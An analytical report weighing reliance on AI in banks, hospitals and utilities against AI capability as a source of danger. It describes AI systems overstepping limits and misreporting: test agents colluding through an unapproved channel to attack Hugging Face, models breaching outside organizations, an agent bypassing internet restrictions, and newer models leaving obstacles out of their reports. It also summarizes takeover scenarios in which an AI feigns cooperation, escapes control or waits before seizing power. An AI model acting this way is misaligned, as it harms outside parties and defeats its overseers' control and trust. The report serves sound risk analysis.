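Driverless cars have a failure rate that can be compared with that of human drivers. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with crash rates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company studied its own cars, but regulators require it to report crashes, which makes the count easier to check. The distance is still too short to compare deaths, because human driving in the United States results in only a little more than one death per 100 million miles.

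### How far AI has entered critical services

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 percent of British financial firms already used AI. Banks used it to detect fraud, improve internal processes and help with customer service. About 55 percent of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent left decisions entirely to AI. The survey predates most of today's AI agents, so AI probably makes a larger share of decisions alone now.

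According to a federal data brief, 71 percent of US hospitals had predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. These tools typically predict which patients will get worse or come back after discharge. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. A doctor usually makes the final decision, but years of relying on the software may make doctors less able to overrule it.

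Power companies use AI mostly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, to look for damage in pictures of lines and equipment, and to search documents. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, staff use a language model to find information in technical records, and the model has no control over the reactor. Water companies use AI to look for leaks, predict demand and adjust pumps or chemical doses. Adoption is probably uneven, because most of the about 50,000 community water systems in the United States are small.

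Regulators want to keep people in charge of physical equipment. In December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control systems, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners advised against letting language models make safety decisions.

Transport has gone furthest in giving AI direct control, since driverless taxis steer and brake by themselves. But taxis are a small part of transport, and a city that loses them for a day still has buses, trains and other cars. Airlines and railways use AI mainly for planning, scheduling and predicting which parts will need maintenance.

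In most of these roles, an AI failure today would slow a service or make it less accurate, but not stop it. But official figures may miss some of the reliance on AI. Thapa and colleagues warn that staff in critical infrastructure also use AI tools without approval, for jobs such as troubleshooting, writing code and analysing incidents. A utility could report that its control room doesn't use AI while an engineer there asks a public chatbot what an alarm means. If that chatbot failed or gave a wrong answer during an emergency, the utility would have no record that anyone had relied on it.

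## Whether danger from AI depends on reliance at all

A chatbot's wrong answer can harm a power plant only if an engineer acts on it. But some of the best-known warnings about AI concern systems that harm people who never used them. If these warnings are right, a society could practise its backup procedures and spread its work over many suppliers, and still be at risk.

### Influence that nobody delegated

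The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the capability view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a system that far exceeds the rest of civilization in at least one of six abilities: improving its own intelligence, planning, persuading people, hacking, developing technology, and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, summarizes how such a system might take over:

1. Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself.
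2. It becomes the main source of its own progress, and its abilities grow very quickly.
3. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan openly.

An AI that can earn money, persuade people or break into computers may be able to get what it needs without permission, so in this scenario nobody has to put it in charge of a bank or a power grid.

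Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems instead of designing them in detail, so they can't choose a system's goals precisely. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a system much more capable than people to take resources that people need to live, even if it isn't hostile to them.

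Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story of how this might happen, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that they offer it only as an example, because nobody can know the details. Yudkowsky often defends this kind of prediction by comparing it to chess, where anyone can predict that the best program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. The comparison is only partly fair, because the chess prediction is based on thousands of earlier games, and nobody has seen an AI compete against a civilization.

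Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI could defeat humanity without superhuman intelligence. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. If that would be worrying, he says, so would an equally large number of AIs without bodies. Unlike those people, the AIs would need computers to run on, which humans would own, at least at first.

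Sienicki and Sienicki think capability alone is a poor measure of danger. For an AI acting on its own, they also consider its autonomy, access to outside systems, ability to keep itself running, strategic skill, and the weakness of the safeguards. Bostrom could reply that a capable enough system can gain the access it lacks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how easily an AI can gain access that nobody gave it.

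### "What failure looks like"

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways that AI could cause a catastrophe once people use it widely. He thinks such a catastrophe would probably not be a sudden takeover by a single malicious system, though he considers that more likely if AI improves very fast.

The first failure happens slowly. AI systems learn by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and raising a company's profit is easier than making its customers better off. At first, improving the measure also serves the real goal. Later, an AI system that runs a police force might lower reported crime by hiding its failures or suppressing complaints.

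For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As society becomes more complex, they need AI to do this too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Many people sense that something is wrong, but there may never be a moment when everyone agrees, partly because people really are getting richer.

The other failure ends suddenly:

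1. Training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
2. Some of the resulting systems seek influence. They also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence.
3. People find these systems useful and give them more responsibility.
4. A few fail badly. An automated company might run off with its investors' money, for example. People get good at fixing small failures, so they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.
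5. Society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from such a failure than from cooperating.
6. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off failures that spread from system to system, and people can't regain control afterwards.

The fourth step resembles Geer's cycle, in which successful fixes remove the warnings. The fifth step depends directly on reliance. Christiano doubts that people could withstand this kind of failure without a large effort to reduce their dependence on machines, and he expects that effort to be expensive.

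Christiano doesn't treat reliance as essential to the danger from AI. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that almost any single factor he described could be removed and some risk would remain.

The least certain step is the appearance of influence-seeking systems. Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce them, though he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

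The economist Robin Hanson disputes the argument on different grounds in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. When someone hires an agent, such as a manager or a lawyer, and can't see everything the agent does, the agent can take something extra, which economists call agency rents. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI does twice as much for people, it may also take twice as much, and people still gain overall. He adds that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. For example, a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage a fortune is not obviously worse off with a smarter adviser.

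Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put this objection to Christiano and reported his answer in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*. Christiano expects AI systems to collect ordinary rents, not unusually large ones, until together they have more influence over the future than people do. Some might then use that influence in a violent conflict. Economists study how much an agent can take, but not what it does with its gains years later. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent.

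Carlier and Davidson's reply shows that Hanson's objection doesn't refute Christiano, but it provides no evidence that AI systems would accumulate as much influence as Christiano describes. They point out that competition could keep rents low, because people can copy an AI system far more easily than they can train another skilled worker.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Payments for labour make up about 60 percent of the US economy, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of demand. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

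AI could weaken this dependence step by step:

1. AI systems do more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people. Companies and governments that keep people in these jobs lose to competitors that don't.
2. Workers lose their wages, and with them their power to strike or to influence what companies make.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and have less reason to care about citizens. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less accountable.
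4. Automated police and armies have no human members who might refuse an order.
5. AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. An ideology that harms its followers can now keep spreading after it has ruined them.
6. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. If AI takes people's jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

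Most of this report is about how much people rely on machines, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry about how little institutions may come to rely on people. In the extreme case, people could no longer afford food or energy because AI systems were using the same land and power for something else. They think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the argument for gradual disempowerment leaves out how everyone would lose power. He argues that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of companies and machines, who are people. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and are few enough to agree on a response. Davidson expects a small group of people to end up with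 extreme power. He guesses that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals are each about ten times as likely as all humans losing control while AI does what it is asked.

In *Also very rough response*, Kulveit and some of his co-authors reply that formal ownership and authority may not be worth much. Shares have value only while a state enforces property rights. A pensioner who loses his pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, he cannot earn a living. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though he has very little say in how they are spent. Another participant answered that British kings lost their power through rebellion and an execution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

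Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that every human would lose control, but much weaker against the claim that most would. If a few hundred people kept all the power and everyone else lost it permanently, the damage could still be catastrophic.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People losing their jobs and influence would organize, protest and vote, as people have often done in response to new technology.

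Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI surveillance and automated policing to make protest less effective. Timing therefore matters, because a strike that could stop a factory in 2026 would have no effect after full automation. Resistance may also be dangerous, since Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come from social conflict over AI that people expect but nobody has yet built.

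### Two imagined worlds

Two extreme cases can help to separate reliance from capability.

In the first imagined world, hospitals, banks and power companies have given most of their work to AI that is no more capable than a careful clerk. It can't make long-term plans or break into computer systems. Nearly everyone uses the same few models, and people have forgotten how to do the work themselves. A fault shared by those models could stop thousands of services for weeks, and if power and water were among them, many people could die. This danger comes almost entirely from reliance, and working fallbacks would remove most of it.

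In the second world, nobody uses AI. One laboratory has built a system that is far better than any person at hacking, persuasion and planning, and keeps it on its own computers for study. Switching it off would not disrupt any hospital or bank. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares would consider this world extremely dangerous, and its people couldn't make it safer by relying on AI less.

However, the people of the second world may still rely heavily on ordinary computers. An AI that can break into a power company's network does far more harm if the company has no manual controls. Keeping manual methods, as Geer advises, would therefore limit some of the damage, even though nobody relied on the AI itself. Manual methods would do little against an AI that worked by persuading people.

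Neither reliance on AI nor great capability is necessary for danger, and real societies will probably have some of both. How much would limiting reliance help then? Suppose that an AI system would do serious harm if it had access to certain important systems. Let D be the chance that people have already given it this access, and T the chance that it could take the access if nobody had. The chance that it has access one way or the other is

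A = D + (1 − D) × T

The table compares a society that has delegated a great deal (D = 50 percent) with one that has delegated nothing (D = 0). The values are invented.

| Chance that the AI can take access (T) | Chance of access if D = 50% | Chance of access if D = 0 | Reduction from delegating nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 55% | 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 33% |
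| 90% | 95% | 90% | 5% |

Refusing to delegate gives almost no protection against a system that can take access for itself, though it works very well against one that can't. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that T is close to 100 percent for a superhuman system. T presumably rises as AI becomes more capable, unless computer security improves at least as fast. As T rises, the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor count on would protect people less from misbehaving AI.

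### The intrusions of 2026

Until 2026, the only evidence on whether danger from AI depends on reliance came from tests and thought experiments. That year, AI agents entered the systems of real organizations that had never given them access.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test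 was scored.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

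Hugging Face had delegated nothing to OpenAI's test agents and would have lost nothing if OpenAI had switched them off. It was harmed anyway, which counts against Geer's claim that people are at risk only from things they depend on. T is clearly above zero for at least some real targets.

The intrusions also weaken the hope that many AI agents would keep one another in check. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part but evidently didn't prevent the attack. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to recognize the agents as its own, which suggests that a developer may not notice quickly when it loses control.

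But OpenAI and Anthropic had given the agents computers, tools and hacking tasks, and then failed to isolate the agents properly. Better isolation might have prevented all of these incidents. In the terms used above, the agents took access to their victims' systems after their developers had accidentally given them access to the internet.

The known harm was also far smaller than a catastrophe. Hugging Face stayed in business, and in September the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for almost $13 billion. In METR's interpretation, the agents were trying to get information about a test. That falls far short of the lasting, hidden plan in Bostrom's third step, and even further short of defeating an organized human response.

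A short record proves little. If five intrusions have happened without a catastrophe, the count alone can't rule out a chance as high as 45 percent per intrusion. The true chance in these incidents was surely far lower, judging by what the agents could do and were trying to do, so more capable agents with other aims would require a new estimate.

### What reliance adds

Reliance can make a given AI system more dangerous by increasing the harm when it fails, giving it access and authority, and making people reluctant to switch it off. These effects need different remedies.

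Fallbacks reduce the harm, whether the AI system has crashed, made a mistake or come under an attacker's control.

Narrow permissions, like those Thapa and colleagues recommend, reduce access. But AI can also gain authority without any formal decision, if officials approve its recommendations because they no longer have time to check them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't mean permanent loss of control, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement.

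A capable system might also encourage reliance. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that works to become trusted and useful, and takes control only after people depend on it for infrastructure, security and important decisions. Waiting would be risky for the AI, because its developers might replace it with a newer model first. But if an AI followed this strategy, years of good service would be no evidence that people could trust it.

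The harm from switching off an AI system depends on who uses it. *Un-unpluggability*, a forum post, lists dependence as one of several properties that make an AI hard to turn off. Another is speed, since a system that gains power fast enough leaves people no time to react. Enough of any one of these properties makes an AI hard to turn off.

A simple rule can show the effect of dependence. Suppose a warning sign appears. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and S the cost of switching the system off. If switching off would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when

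p > S / L

If a system could cause a $1 billion loss and stopping it costs $1 million, people should stop it once the chance of that loss reaches 0.1 percent. If they rely on the system so much that stopping it costs $100 million, they should wait until the chance reaches 10 percent. (Reliance may also raise the possible loss. If it grows to $10 billion, the threshold is 1 percent.) So even careful people will tolerate stronger warning signs from a system they need. The company that decides may also count the full cost of stopping but only part of the possible loss, because much of the loss would fall on others.

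### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies will be slow to switch AI off because it earns them money. They say that when models in tests planned to steal copies of themselves, companies found reasons to dismiss each case and kept the models running.

After the intrusions of 2026, however, both companies stopped some of their work.

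| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests involving outside systems, and its riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
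| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks.

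These decisions count against a strong version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. Two companies in a close race gave up weeks of work on their most valuable products, and OpenAI did so more than once.

But most of what the companies stopped was work on systems that customers did not yet rely on. Anthropic released one new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after announcing its pause, and another, Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to customers in early September, between its two rounds of pauses. No hospital or bank had to give up a tool it was using every day. The companies lost time, which is a much smaller S than withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

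The pauses were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it must have resumed at least some training and testing by then. OpenAI may have fixed the problems, or it may have been under too much pressure to wait longer. The new models are more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which raises some doubt that the problems were fixed.

The pauses therefore show that companies will stop AI development for a few weeks after a frightening incident. They are weak evidence that anyone would withdraw an AI system that hospitals, banks and governments use every day. Nobody has tried that yet, and it becomes more disruptive with each month of wider use. Even a company willing to accept the disruption could switch off only the copies it controls. If a very capable system had already copied itself to other computers, the main obstacle would be reaching those copies rather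 than the disruption from shutting them down.
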